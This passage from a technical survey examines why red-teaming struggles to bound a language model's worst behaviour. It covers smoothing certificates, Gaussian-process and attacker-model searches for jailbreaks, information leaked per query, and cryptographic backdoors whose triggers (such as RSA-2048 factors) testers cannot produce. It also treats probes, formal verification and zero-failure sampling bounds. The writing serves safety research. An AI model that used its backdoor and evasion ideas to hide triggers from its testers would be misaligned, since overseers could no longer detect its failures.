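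Some certificates also rest on assumptions about attacks. SmoothLLM, a defence that Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of its added text have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two small language models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and found that attack success rates fell gradually as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero. In one case, their fitted curve levelled off at a success rate of 1.3 percent.

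They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that after k character changes the attack still succeeds with probability of at most, for example, 5 percent. In their example, k is 6, and ten copies of the prompt are typically enough for the defence to work with 95 percent probability. But the 5 percent comes from attacks they had already run. An adversary can search for added text that is more likely to work after character changes, so the figure has the same weakness as a Lipschitz constant estimated from observed slopes.

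### From one prompt to all prompts

Like the certificates for image classifiers, a smoothing certificate covers only inputs close to a particular prompt. A worst-case claim would need certified regions that together cover every text an adversary could send.

Each certified region covers a tiny fraction of the possible texts. In the spam experiment, the median region contains about 10^73 texts. But a vocabulary of only 10,000 words allows 10^912 texts of 228 words, so covering them would take about 10^839 regions of that size. Each certificate uses 5,000 runs of the original classifier, so a million runs certify 200 texts. Each certificate holds with 95 percent confidence, so up to ten of the 200 could be wrong on average.

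Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance only approximates similarity of meaning. The two cancellation requests, for example, are seven edits apart, more than twice the mean radius for film reviews. In a separate test on 200 film reviews, an attack that replaces important words with similar ones cut a smoothed classifier's accuracy from 86 to 48.5 percent, using at most 3,000 queries per review. The certificates do not rule this out, because the attack can change more words than they cover.

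## Assuming a typical model instead of the worst one

Every lower bound so far comes from a function built to defeat the search. Benning notes that such a function returns 0 for every query, which gives the searcher nothing to guide the next one, and that a function drawn at random would rarely do this. If real models are more like random draws, a search may need far fewer queries than the worst case requires.

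In *average-case analysis*, the searcher starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the functions f could be. A worst-case guarantee holds for every f in a class, while an average-case guarantee holds with some probability, such as 95 percent, over functions drawn from the prior. A developer has only one model to test, so they can trust an average-case guarantee only as far as they can trust that this model resembles a typical draw.

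Under the uniform prior of the no-free-lunch theorem, querying one input provides no information about any other. A more useful prior gives similar inputs similar scores.

### Gaussian processes and the upper-confidence rule

The most common prior of this kind is a *Gaussian process*. It treats the scores of any finite set of inputs as jointly normal random variables, so each score follows a bell curve and any two scores can be correlated.

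1. Choose a prior mean m, the expected score of an input before any query.
2. Choose a *kernel*, a formula for the covariance between the scores of two inputs. The squared-exponential kernel is s² · exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance between the inputs, s is the standard deviation of a score before any query, and ℓ is the *length scale*, the distance over which scores stay similar.
3. After each query, compute two numbers for every input x: the posterior mean μ(x), which is the updated estimate of its score, and the posterior standard deviation σ(x), which measures the remaining uncertainty.
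4. Query the input with the highest value of μ(x) + cσ(x), where c is a positive number, and return to step 3.

The fourth step is the *upper-confidence rule*. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) proved the first convergence rates for it in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*.

Let ρ = exp(−r²/2ℓ²) be the correlation between the score of x and that of the queried input. After a single exact query with score y, the estimate for x is μ(x) = m + ρ(y − m) and its uncertainty is σ(x) = s√(1 − ρ²). Close to the queried input, ρ is almost 1, so the estimate is close to y and the uncertainty is close to 0. Far away, ρ is almost 0, so the query changes almost nothing.

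Suppose inputs lie on the line from 0 to 1, m, s and ℓ are all 0.2, and c = 2. The team has queried the input 0.1, which scored 0.5, and the input 0.9, which scored 0.1. The table compares four inputs the team could query next.

| Input | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Mean plus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
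| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The rule picks 0.3. The input 0.2 has a higher expected score, but its score is less uncertain because it is so close to a queried input. The input 0.5 has a more uncertain score, but its expected score is lower.

The theory requires a larger c, which grows slowly during the search. For a menu of one million prompts, the theorem of Srinivas and colleagues sets c to about 7.9 at the thousandth query. If the prior is right, then with 95 percent probability every prompt's true score stays within c standard deviations of its estimate in every round. The highest value of μ(x) + cσ(x) is therefore a probabilistic upper bound on max f, and some stopping rules use it. This bound resembles the Piyavskii–Shubert envelope, but its validity depends on the prior instead of a Lipschitz constant.

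### Where dimension still enters

Many results about Gaussian processes are worst-case rather than average-case results. They cover the worst case over all functions whose roughness, as measured by a chosen kernel, stays below a limit. Besides the squared-exponential kernel, researchers often use the *Matérn* family, in which a parameter ν sets the smoothness. A random draw from a Matérn prior has continuous derivatives of every order below ν.

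Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, proved that for Matérn kernels and exact scores, the smallest shortfall any search can guarantee after n queries shrinks as n^(−ν/d). *Convergence Rates of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling for Efficient Global Optimization* (2026) proves that Thompson sampling, which draws a random function from the posterior and queries its peak, also achieves this rate.

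Any search needs more queries when the scores are noisy. *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher, 2017) proves lower bounds on the number of queries of order (1/ε)^(2+d/ν) for Matérn kernels and (1/ε²)(log 1/ε)^(d/2) for the squared-exponential kernel. The proof places one smooth bump at an unknown point of a grid. This is the earlier argument about a single hidden failure, except that the kernel limits how narrow the bump can be.

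The table shows how much these bounds grow when the tolerance shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, with the Lipschitz count for comparison.

| Assumption about f | Growth in 8 dimensions | Growth in 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, exact scores | 100 million times | 10^20 times |
| Matérn with ν = 2.5, exact scores | 1,600 times | 100 million times |
| Matérn with ν = 2.5, noisy scores | 160,000 times | 10 billion times |
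| Squared-exponential, noisy scores | 1,600 times | 100,000 times |

Smoother functions take far fewer queries, but the number still grows exponentially with the dimension. Better algorithms can't change this for Matérn kernels, because existing ones already match the lower bound on cumulative regret, according to *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025).

The truly average-case results look much better. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proves that if f is drawn from a known Gaussian process with a smooth enough Matérn kernel, the cumulative regret of the upper-confidence rule after T rounds grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors. In the older bound, the exponent of T was (ν + d)/(2ν + d), which approaches 1 as d grows, and a bound with exponent 1 doesn't guarantee that the average regret per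 round falls. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) improves the bounds for Thompson sampling and relaxes the smoothness condition.

In these results, the dimension has moved from the exponent of T into the constants, the logarithms and the smoothness condition, where it can still make the bounds much weaker. For the squared-exponential kernel, the original regret bound of Srinivas and colleagues is √(T(log T)^(d+1)). For a million rounds in eight dimensions, this is about 135 million, ignoring constants, although the total regret cannot exceed one million when scores run from 0 to 1.

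As a simplified example of a typical draw in a large space, suppose a 40-dimensional cube has two regions per axis, or about 1.1 trillion in all, and each region has an independent random score with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. A million queries find a highest score of about 0.69 on average, while the worst region scores about 0.91. The search does far better than the worst-case guarantee in 40 dimensions, because a random function has many bad regions, but the gap of about 0.22 is still more than twice the tolerance of 0.1.

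### Bayesian red teaming

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to apply these methods to red teaming. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023) had already used Bayesian optimization to find adversarial prompts.

Lee and colleagues started from a large pool of user messages written by people or language models. A separate neural network turned each message into an embedding, and a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel used the embedding to predict how offensive the target's reply would be. An automatic classifier scored the actual replies. The program first queried random messages from the pool, then chose batches by *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a message would beat the best result so far, minus a penalty for resembling earlier successes. A second version of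 the program could also replace words in the messages it chose.

The table gives the share of queries that produced an offensive reply. BlenderBot-3B is an early open chatbot, and Marv and Friend Chat are chatbots based on GPT-3.5.

| Target and pool | Queries | Random choice | Guided choice | Guided choice with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-3B, messages by a language model | 20,000 | 0.8% | 10.3% | 39.1% |
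| BlenderBot-3B, adversarial dialogues | 20,000 | 25.2% | 50.2% | 65.2% |
| Marv, adversarial dialogues | 5,000 | 35.5% | 76.3% | 82.8% |
| Friend Chat, adversarial dialogues | 5,000 | 10.7% | 40.4% | 64.2% |

The gain was largest where failures were rare. The pool in the first row contained one million messages, so a failure rate of 0.8 percent implies about 8,000 failures. The guided search found roughly 2,060 of them, about a quarter, after querying 2 percent of the pool. Two baselines that used language models to write new test messages reached between 5.4 and 12.0 percent, even though they had first seen the target's replies to the whole pool.

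When Lee and colleagues removed messages that were themselves offensive, the success rate of the best version of the search on the same pool fell from 41.2 to 15.6 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for random choice. So the Gaussian process still helped find less obvious failures, but part of its success had come from easy ones. The experiment counted varied failures and was not designed to bound the worst score. The search could reach only messages in the pool and small edits of them.

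*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a later system from Google DeepMind, learns the prior from other models. It uses earlier models' scores on the same prompts to estimate which prompts tend to fail together. When a new model fails on one prompt, the system raises its failure estimates for related prompts. It found failures at about two to five times the rate of other methods that generate tests with language models. The prior can mislead if the new model behaves unlike its predecessors, so the system groups models by their past scores and gives no performance estimate for a model whose group contains fewer than three models.

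*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies failures that can be missed because the model's replies are sampled at random. Its method runs each prompt a few times, ranks the prompts that have not yet failed by how likely they are to fail later, and uses the remaining runs on the highest-ranked ones.

### Attacker models as priors

An attacker language model also works as a prior, in this case over prompts, because it assigns a probability to every prompt it could write. Let Q be the total probability it assigns to prompts on which the target fails. In n independent attempts, it finds at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^n. If Q is one in a million, a million attempts have a 63 percent chance of finding one. If Q is one in a billion, the chance is 0.1 percent. Feedback from earlier attempts helps if it raises Q.

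This concentration makes the search practical, since a uniform choice among 10^100 strings would almost never produce a sentence. It also means that the attacker will effectively never try most strings. A fluent 20-token prompt whose tokens each have probability 0.3 has a probability of about 3.5 × 10^(−11). A meaningless string of the same length whose tokens each have probability one in 100,000 has a probability of 10^(−100), so the attacker could run for the lifetime of the universe without trying it.

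In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) compared an adaptive attacker with static replay, which sends stored test prompts unchanged. They tested seven models, with runs of 1,000 rounds on two sets of text prompts and 3,200 rounds on tasks for AI agents. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the adaptive tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged the results of both methods. Failures included false claims and needless refusals as well as harmful answers.

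CART chooses among 12 risk categories by Thompson sampling. It starts with a uniform prior over each category's failure rate and updates it after every test. One harmless result lowers the expected rate only from 1/2 to 1/3, so CART can still choose that category again. In one run of 99 rounds, the first 12 covered every category and found no failures, so a team that stopped there would have reported a null result. The first failure came in round 13, and 58 of the 87 rounds after the first 12 went to the two weakest categories.

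The adaptive method found a higher failure rate than static replay for every model with a baseline. In a separate experiment on Kimi K2.6, Zhang and colleagues tried all 49 combinations of seven attackers and seven judges. The discovered failure rate ranged from 8.1 to 77 percent, compared with 0 to 5.5 percent for static replay. The choice of attacker explained 73.9 percent of the variation between combinations, and the choice of judge explained 5.6 percent.

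Zhang and colleagues warn that these figures are not failure rates in ordinary use and note that they did not test them for statistical significance. Static replay also lacks both feedback and an attacker to write new prompts, so the comparison cannot isolate the value of feedback. That would require the same attacker to write prompts without seeing earlier results.

When the discovered failure rate levels off, it has done so for one attacker, and another attacker's may level off at a different value. With GPT-5.5 as the attacker, the rate, averaged over the judges, moved only from 57.73 to 57.83 percent between the 225th and 285th cases. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the estimate becomes stable with a larger budget. With Gemini as the attacker, the average for the same target was 12.7 percent.

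Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how attack success depends on the relative abilities of attacker and target. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 target models and 50 harmful behaviours. An attack on a behaviour counted as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and for each pair they took the best of four attack methods.

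They measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker's share is a and the target's is t, the *capability gap* is

δ = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t)).

For most targets, success followed an S-shaped curve in δ. The median curve is 1/(1 + exp(0.79 − 1.73δ)). An attacker that answers 62 percent of the questions correctly has a predicted success rate of about 9 percent against a target that answers 80 percent correctly. The predicted rate is 31 percent for an attacker as capable as its target. When δ was below −3.5, success never exceeded 20 percent.

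So the same model can look more than three times as safe when a weaker attacker tests it. But the curve doesn't fit every model. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their test scores predicted, perhaps because of heavier safety training. A small model trained specifically to attack could also do better than its general knowledge suggests.

Low success rates can also reflect a narrow choice of methods. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) searched over attack strategies instead of individual prompts. It raised the average success rate on models held out from development by 17.0 percentage points over the strongest baseline. It also gained up to 16 points on leading models that earlier methods had rarely broken, so those models had looked safer partly because earlier searches used a narrower set of strategies.

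### When the prior is wrong

Anyone can confirm a failure by sending the same input again, whatever prior guided the search that found it. But a search that finds no failures is evidence of safety only to the extent that its prior gave real failures a fair chance of being tried, and judging that chance is a large part of interpreting the result.

Suppose inputs again lie on the line from 0 to 1. The model scores 0 almost everywhere, but around 0.3 there is a failure about 0.04 wide, where the score reaches 1. The team uses a prior mean of 0 and a squared-exponential kernel with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a length scale of 0.5. It queries 0, 0.5 and 1, and all three score 0.

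The posterior mean is now 0 everywhere, and the posterior standard deviation is at most 0.04. With c = 2, the upper bound never exceeds 0.08, which is within the tolerance of 0.1, so the team stops and calls the model safe. Under the team's prior, a score of 1 at the input 0.3 would be about 25 standard deviations from the estimate.

With a length scale of 0.02, the same three queries would have left the standard deviation at 0.3 in most places and the upper bound at 0.6. The team would have continued, and 51 evenly spaced queries would have been enough to bring the bound below 0.1 if all had scored 0, but one would have landed on the failure. In eight dimensions, grids with a spacing of one length scale would take 6,561 queries for the long scale and about 46 trillion for the short one. A team with a budget of one million queries therefore has a strong incentive to believe that the length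 scale is long.

Estimating the length scale from the scores fails for the same reason as estimating a Lipschitz constant. Three scores of zero fit a long scale at least as well as a short one. More generally, Bull proved that if a search by expected improvement uses standard estimates of the prior's parameters, there are smooth functions on which it almost certainly never comes close to the optimum, even with unlimited queries. The estimated variance shrinks too fast, so the search stops exploring.

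The function in Bull's illustration is constant on some stretches, which has probability zero under the Gaussian process. A language model that refuses nearly all harmful requests also has a constant score, 0, over large parts of the input space, so the models that developers most want to certify are among the least typical draws from this prior.

A prior learned from other models has a similar weakness. In the version of ProEval that works directly from past scores, a prompt's variance is the variance of its scores across earlier models. If every earlier model scored 0 on a prompt, the estimated variance is 0, and the system predicts a score of 0 for the new model with complete certainty. This prior would miss a trigger that exists only in the new model, however many other prompts the team queried.

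Bull's remedy is to use a more cautious estimate of the variance and to choose some queries at random. If a fixed share of the queries, such as 10 percent, is uniformly random, the search regains the best possible worst-case rate, n^(−ν/d), up to logarithmic factors. In the running example, 100,000 of the million queries would be random, and the other 900,000 could still follow the prior. But the guarantee again depends on the full dimension d. It also requires the roughness of f to stay below some limit, and Bull points out that no estimate of that roughness is always reliable.

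## When the searcher sees more than outputs

So far the searcher has seen only scores. A developer can also read the model's token probabilities, gradients, weights and activations (the numbers the network computes internally).

The two-models argument relies on two assumptions, that the searcher learns only from scores and that some failing model matches the safe one on every queried input. Richer access weakens the first assumption. It also makes the second harder to satisfy, because the failing model must then match more than the safe model's scores. The table orders the kinds of access by how much one query reveals.

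| Access | What one query reveals | Effect on the two-models argument |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Whether the output fails | None, since the argument already allows for graded scores |
| Graded score | How bad the output is | None, but partial failures can guide the search |
| Token probabilities | How likely each possible next token was | The failing model must also match the safe one on rare outputs |
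| Gradients | How the score changes in every direction | It must also match the slopes |
| Activations | How the network processed this input | It must also match the internal computation |
| Weights | The whole function | The argument fails, because the weights determine the score of every input |

Token probabilities remove much of the sampling noise. Suppose a harmful reply opens with ten specific tokens, each with probability 0.25 given the ones before. The model produces that opening about once in a million tries. A tester who sees token probabilities can calculate this rate from a single pass through the network, but only for an opening they have thought to check.

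### Information per query

Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure how much the extra detail helps an attacker. They assume the attacker is trying to infer an unknown property T, such as whether an instruction gets a harmful reply, from the signal Z that the model returns. The mutual information I(Z;T) is the average number of bits that one reply reveals about T. If no reply reveals more than I bits, N replies reveal at most N·I bits, so the number of queries needed grows in proportion to 1/I.

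The full bound is N ≥ log₂(1/η)/I, where η is the permitted probability of error. It assumes that each reply depends only on the query, T and fresh randomness. The logarithm is wrong for some targets. If T is a yes-or-no property and one reply settles it, that reply carries one bit and a single query is enough, but the formula gives seven for η = 0.01. The logarithm suits attackers who must combine many noisy hints. This problem does not affect the dependence on 1/I.

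Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, on three tasks: extracting hidden instructions, jailbreaking, and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget. They plotted the number of queries against the estimated information per query on logarithmic scales, where the theory predicts a slope of −1. The seven models' average slopes were between −1.03 and −0.97 for adaptive attacks, and between −0.32 and 0.26 for attacks that ignored earlier replies.

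Kaneko and Baldwin found that attackers who saw only the model's answer needed about a thousand queries to succeed. With logits, the raw numbers behind the token probabilities, they needed about a hundred, and with the model's full reasoning they needed a few dozen. So when outside testers who see only answers find nothing, that is weaker evidence that the model is safe than the same result from testers who used as many queries with more access. But the study capped attacks at 2,000 queries, so its results describe failures that are fairly easy to find.

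Locating a single failure among a billion inputs takes about 30 bits of information. A query almost certainly returns a harmless answer, so it provides only about 3 × 10^(−8) bits on average. More detail about a harmless answer helps only if it carries information about where the failure is.

### Gradients and hidden bumps

A gradient contains one number for every coordinate of the input, so it seems to carry a lot of information. For a prompt of 20 tokens with 256 numbers each, that is 5,120 numbers. A tester who sees only scores needs 5,121 queries to estimate one gradient, so a million queries are enough for 195 gradients. A developer with the weights can compute a gradient with a few times the computation of one evaluation.

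In the worst case, all those numbers are zero. Benning repeats the hidden-bump argument for functions whose gradients change at a limited rate, with a rounded bump in place of the cone. In the proof, every query returns a score of 0 and a gradient of 0, and a bump still fits in the gap the queries leave. The function is flat away from the bump, so second and higher derivatives are zero there too. A grid search that ignores gradients is therefore still optimal.

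Gradients help when the score slopes towards its maximum from everywhere. The *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition* makes this precise. For some μ > 0 and every input x,

μ(max f − f(x)) ≤ ½‖∇f(x)‖²,

so the gradient can be small only where the score is close to the maximum. Suppose also that the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance. If the searcher repeatedly moves from x to x + ∇f(x)/M, each step multiplies the remaining gap by at most 1 − μ/M, as long as the search stays in a region where both conditions hold. With μ/M = 0.01, the gap falls from 1 to 0.1 in 230 steps, and the dimension does not appear in the calculation.

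The condition also provides a certificate, because the gap is at most ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2μ). One harmless input with a gradient of zero would prove that no input scores higher, which shows how much the condition assumes. A model that scores 0 on most inputs and fails on a few violates the condition, so the team would have to rule out such a model before relying on the certificate. Benning considers the condition unrealistic for machine learning.

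Because text is made of discrete tokens, a step along the gradient usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any prompt. The gradient can suggest which tokens to replace, but the searcher still has to evaluate each replacement.

### What an attacker does not know

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) considers an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the distribution of inputs, their correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set or the algorithm's random choices. After q yes-or-no queries to the trained classifier, the attacker must commit to a rule that shifts each input by at most a fixed distance. The attack succeeds if this rule causes at least half as many errors as the best possible rule.

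Let s be the highest probability, over all the classifiers that training could have produced, with which any single rule succeeds. If κ is the permitted probability of failure, then

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s).

The proof is a counting argument. There are at most 2^q possible sequences of answers, so the attacker has at most 2^q rules to choose from. Each rule works with probability at most s, so the probability that at least one works is at most 2^q · s, and this bound must be at least 1 − κ.

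The bound is high when training could have produced many classifiers that err in very different places. Głuch and Urbanke describe this as the decision boundary having high entropy. But the logarithm makes large bounds hard to obtain. With κ = 0.01 and s equal to one in a million, the bound is only 20 queries. Proving that an attacker needs a million queries would require an s of about 2^(−1,000,000).

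The theorem covers classifiers with two labels, on tasks where every input has one correct label, and does not cover language models. Głuch and Urbanke apply it to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training example, on data from two parallel line segments. The classifier's errors along one stretch depend only on nearby training examples, so queries there reveal little about other stretches, and the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the training set. For networks with quadratic units that separate two concentric spheres, the lower bound on queries is proportional to the dimension. Głuch and Urbanke suspect that linear classifiers and ordinary neural networks may be far easier to attack than nearest-neighbour classifiers.

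An attacker who knows the training set and the learning algorithm needs no queries if the algorithm is deterministic, because the attacker can rebuild the classifier and study the copy. A developer with the weights likewise needs no black-box queries and can compute any score directly, so the remaining limit is computation.

### Triggers that nobody can produce

Researchers in AI alignment illustrate this limit with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that codebreakers have been trying to factor since it was published as a challenge. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains the two factors. The model can check for them with one multiplication, but the red team would have to factor the number to write a failing prompt. The team could read the weights, understand exactly what the model does and still be unable to make it fail. If someone later published the factors,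 they might well appear in the model's input.

Such a trigger can become available quickly, as happened with a smaller number. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher factored the 896-bit challenge number in September 2026 with the help of Claude and idle graphics processors. A model that used those factors as its trigger would have passed every test in August. On 1 December 2026, the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* listed RSA-2048 as still unbroken and estimated that factoring it with the best classical method would be about 35 billion times harder than the record. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) also describes 2048-bit keys as secure.

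A model can also fail only under a simple condition, such as a date in 2030 appearing in the prompt. A tester who finds this condition by reading the weights can then write the date into a prompt. The factoring example is hard because its trigger is easier to recognise than to produce.

One proposed remedy, *relaxed adversarial training*, lets the adversary describe a failing input without writing it, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer that can inspect the model then judges how the model would behave on such inputs and how likely they are to occur. Another proposal lets the adversary change the model's activations directly, so that the model acts as if it had seen the factors.

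Both ideas depend on understanding the network, and a model could scramble its check beyond recognition. It is hard in general to tell whether two circuits compute the same function. A description may also fit no input. For example, nobody has proved that any text has a SHA-512 hash (a standard digital fingerprint) of all zeros. Changing activations can also make a harmless model misbehave, because the model may contain circuits for predicting what a hostile person would do.

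### Cryptographic backdoors

Srivastava proves a version of the idea for testers who cannot see the weights.

1. Each input is a pair of n-bit strings, x and π. The model contains a *one-way function* g, which is easy to compute but hard to invert.
2. The model misbehaves if g(π) = x, and is safe on all other pairs.
3. A tester who picks both strings at random triggers a failure with probability 2^(−n).
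4. The deployment environment holds a *trapdoor*, a secret that makes g easy to invert. It can take any x, calculate a matching π and trigger a failure every time.

No tester with a realistic amount of computing power can distinguish this model from a safe one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The proof requires that the tester cannot compute g. Otherwise, the tester could pick any π, compute x = g(π) and submit the pair. Srivastava stresses that the theorem fails without this condition, so it does not hold when the tester can read g from the weights.

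The result also holds with less cryptography than the construction uses. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the input contains a secret password of n random bits. A tester finds the password in m queries with probability at most m/2^n, regardless of computing power, while anyone who knows it can trigger the failure. A developer could read a password stored in the weights, but if the model stored only a one-way hash of it, the developer would see the check and be unable to satisfy it, as with RSA-2048.

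*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) gives a first construction in which a malicious trainer adds a digital signature check to any classifier. Without the signing key, nobody who can only query the model can efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. Someone who inspects the weights may still find the check.

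The second construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" produces a backdoor that stays undetectable even to a searcher with full access to the weights and training data. It applies to simple networks in which the first layer is random and only the last is trained. The trainer draws the random layer from a secretly altered distribution, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network.

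Later researchers brought these ideas closer to language models. In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic checks into transformers, so that even a defender with the weights cannot feasibly produce the trigger. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) hid backdoors in deeper networks using program obfuscation, which scrambles code while preserving what it computes. However, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) showed that a defender can remove some backdoors without detecting them.

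The table shows what a tester gains from the weights in each case, assuming that nobody has obfuscated the network.

| Hidden failure | Can the tester see the mechanism? | Can the tester produce a failing input? |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava's random trigger set | Yes | Yes, by solving the polynomial for a low hash value |
| Srivastava's trapdoor | Yes | Yes, by computing x from π |
| Factors of RSA-2048 | Yes | Only by factoring the number |
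| Altered random layer | No | Only by methods that work equally well on an honest network |

The result in the last row holds only if its cryptographic assumptions do. One version of the construction assumes that problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. *Is RSA broken?* links to an initial assessment by CIRG, a panel of 21 cryptographers, of Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography. It is worth checking whether those findings affect this result before relying on it.

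All these backdoors were deliberately constructed. They show that no efficient inspection method works on every network, but not that ordinary training produces such networks.

### What probes add

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and guesses whether the model is in a particular state, such as responding to a trigger. Srivastava calculates how many samples a tester with a probe needs to estimate the deployment risk. The probe's quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, where α₀ is the share of ordinary inputs that it labels correctly and α₁ is the share of triggers that it catches. To estimate the risk to within a, with a probability of error of at most η, the theorem asks for

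18/(γ²a²) · ln(12/η)

samples from deployment and as many from the test distribution. For a probe that is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of input, γ is 0.9. With a = 0.05 and η = 0.05, the formula gives about 48,700 samples of each kind.

The theorem is attractive because this number does not depend on how rare triggers are in testing. But it requires samples from deployment, which a red team usually lacks before release. A tester who has them and can score the model's outputs doesn't need a probe, because by Hoeffding's inequality the average score on 738 of them is just as accurate.

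The tester must also know how accurate the probe is, but measuring α₁ takes examples of triggers, and a red team that had those would already have found the failure. If the probe responds to known triggers but not to the hidden one, the estimate will be too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the data. The proof also wrongly treats the loss on triggers multiplied by their frequency as if it were the loss itself when correcting for the probe's mistakes. The estimate is therefore biased unless the probe is perfect, and the 48,700 is at best a rough guide.

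Even a correct estimate would support only a rate claim, not a worst-case claim.

*Activation oracles* are language models trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. Qureshi reports that they can recover hidden information but sometimes invent explanations. They may recognise that a backdoor has become active, but the AI safety researcher Owain Evans is less optimistic that they can discover a dormant one or identify its trigger. A dormant backdoor may leave little trace in the activations on ordinary inputs. A monitor that reads activations may therefore be more useful after release, when it can catch a failure as it begins, than in a search for the input that causes it.

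### Formal verification

Formal verification uses the model's weights to prove a bound for every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tried. It can establish a worst-case claim without assuming that the score is smooth.

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) verified properties of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 internal units that either pass their input on or output zero. That allows up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations, but the method avoids checking most of them. The paper also proved that verifying such properties is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every network.

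Faster methods calculate each layer's range of possible values from the previous layer's range. The ranges are always valid, but they tend to widen from layer to layer until the output range is too wide to be useful. Researchers have used refined versions on image classifiers with millions of parameters, mostly to prove that small changes to one image cannot alter its label. Results for text, such as the smoothing certificates for LLaVA-Guard, cover even less. No published proof appears to cover every prompt to a language model of the size people now use.

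A proof also needs an exact definition of failure, and nobody has one for "harmful reply". A developer could use the judge model as the definition and try to prove that it never scores a reply above τ. The proof would have to cover two large networks and every possible reply, and its guarantee would be only as reliable as the judge. For a model with a cryptographic trigger, a verifier might have to solve the underlying cryptographic problem to determine whether any input causes a failure.

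Developers can avoid having to verify arbitrary networks by training a model so that a proof is easier to find. Newhouse and colleagues did this by capping the weights of their transformers, but their language model lost much of its accuracy when the bound was small enough to be useful.

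## Bounding how often a model fails, and weighing a search that found nothing

Even if a red team cannot prove how bad a model's worst output is, it can use random sampling to bound how often the model fails. The team only has to draw inputs independently from a specified distribution, such as last month's user prompts, and be able to recognise a failure. This method makes no assumption about smoothness, and the number of samples it needs does not depend on the dimension of the input space.

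### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the failure rate on this distribution. One draw is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. If that probability is below 5 percent, the team can reject the value of p with 95 percent confidence after a clean sample. The largest value it cannot reject solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

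The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, traces such bounds to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983.

| Samples without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
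| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

With the running budget of one million queries, a sample with no failures is consistent with a failure rate of up to three in a million. One failure raises this bound to 4.7 in a million, and two raise it to 6.3.

The confidence level describes how often the method errs. If a team tested 20 models whose failure rates were all exactly at the bound, about one would show no failures. The team must also fix n before it looks at the results, which many teams don't do in real searches.

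Each draw needs only one reply, rather than the 185 per prompt that it took to estimate f(x) to within 0.1, because the rate averages over both prompts and the model's random choices. If the judge catches only 80 percent of failures, it flags them at a rate of 0.8p, so the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n.

A partial proof can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a developer who wants to show that a program fails at most once in a billion runs. Sampling alone would take about three billion clean runs. If the developer proves the program correct everywhere except in a region that comes up once in a million runs, failures can occur only in that region, so about 3,000 clean samples from it are enough. Developers of large language models do not appear to have a proof that covers nearly all of their users' prompts.

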